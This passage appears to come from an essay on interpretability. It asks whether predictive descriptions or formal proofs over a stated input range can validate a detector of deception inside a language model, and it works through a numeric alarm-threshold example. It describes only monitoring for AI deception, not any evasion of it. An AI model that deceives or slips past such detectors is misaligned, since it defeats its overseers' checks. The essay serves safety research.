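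So the range of tests has to include interventions as well as new inputs. That is still not quite enough, because an exact copy of the network would predict the result of every intervention without showing what the network's parts are. But it is hard to see how a short description could predict all those results unless it captured something the cases really had in common. For a description that did, usefulness and knowledge of the kind may be the same, though no detector has been tested this way. For one that predicts less, Popper's complaint about instrumentalism still applies.

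### Guarantees for a stated range

A proof about every input in a stated range provides more than a good track record but less than a full account. The compact proofs for group operations are an example.

For example, suppose the detector computes a score from two activations, $u$ and $v$, and raises an alarm if

$$2u - v > 4$$

Suppose someone also proves that $u$ is at least 3 and $v$ is at most 1 for every prompt made of ten words from a certain list of 100. The score is then at least 5, so the detector raises an alarm on every such prompt. There are $100^{10}$ of these prompts, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years. The proof rules out a miss on any of them, whereas the 1,000 successful tests only made misses unlikely.

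A guarantee over an exactly stated range of inputs is a stronger claim than a good benchmark score. Its truth does not depend on anyone's interests, and more than one explanation can satisfy it. But people still choose the range, and the guarantee applies only within it. If the model works differently on prompts longer than those in the range, the guarantee can still be true.

For the detector, the right range is hard to state. A list of words and a maximum length define a set of prompts precisely, but "all deceptive answers" does not define a set that a proof can use. A researcher could instead prove that the alarm sounds whenever $u$ is at least 3 and $v$ is at most 1. The user would then need to know whether every deceptive answer produces those activations, which is the original question of what deception is inside the model.

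A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay asked whether researchers could cover all the relevant data with regions, each with its own mechanistic explanation, even if no single explanation held everywhere. A dozen such explanations might serve most purposes as well as a general one, provided that a user could tell which region a new prompt belonged to. But a collection of billions would be more like the list of weights, which is correct for every input but too long for anyone to understand.
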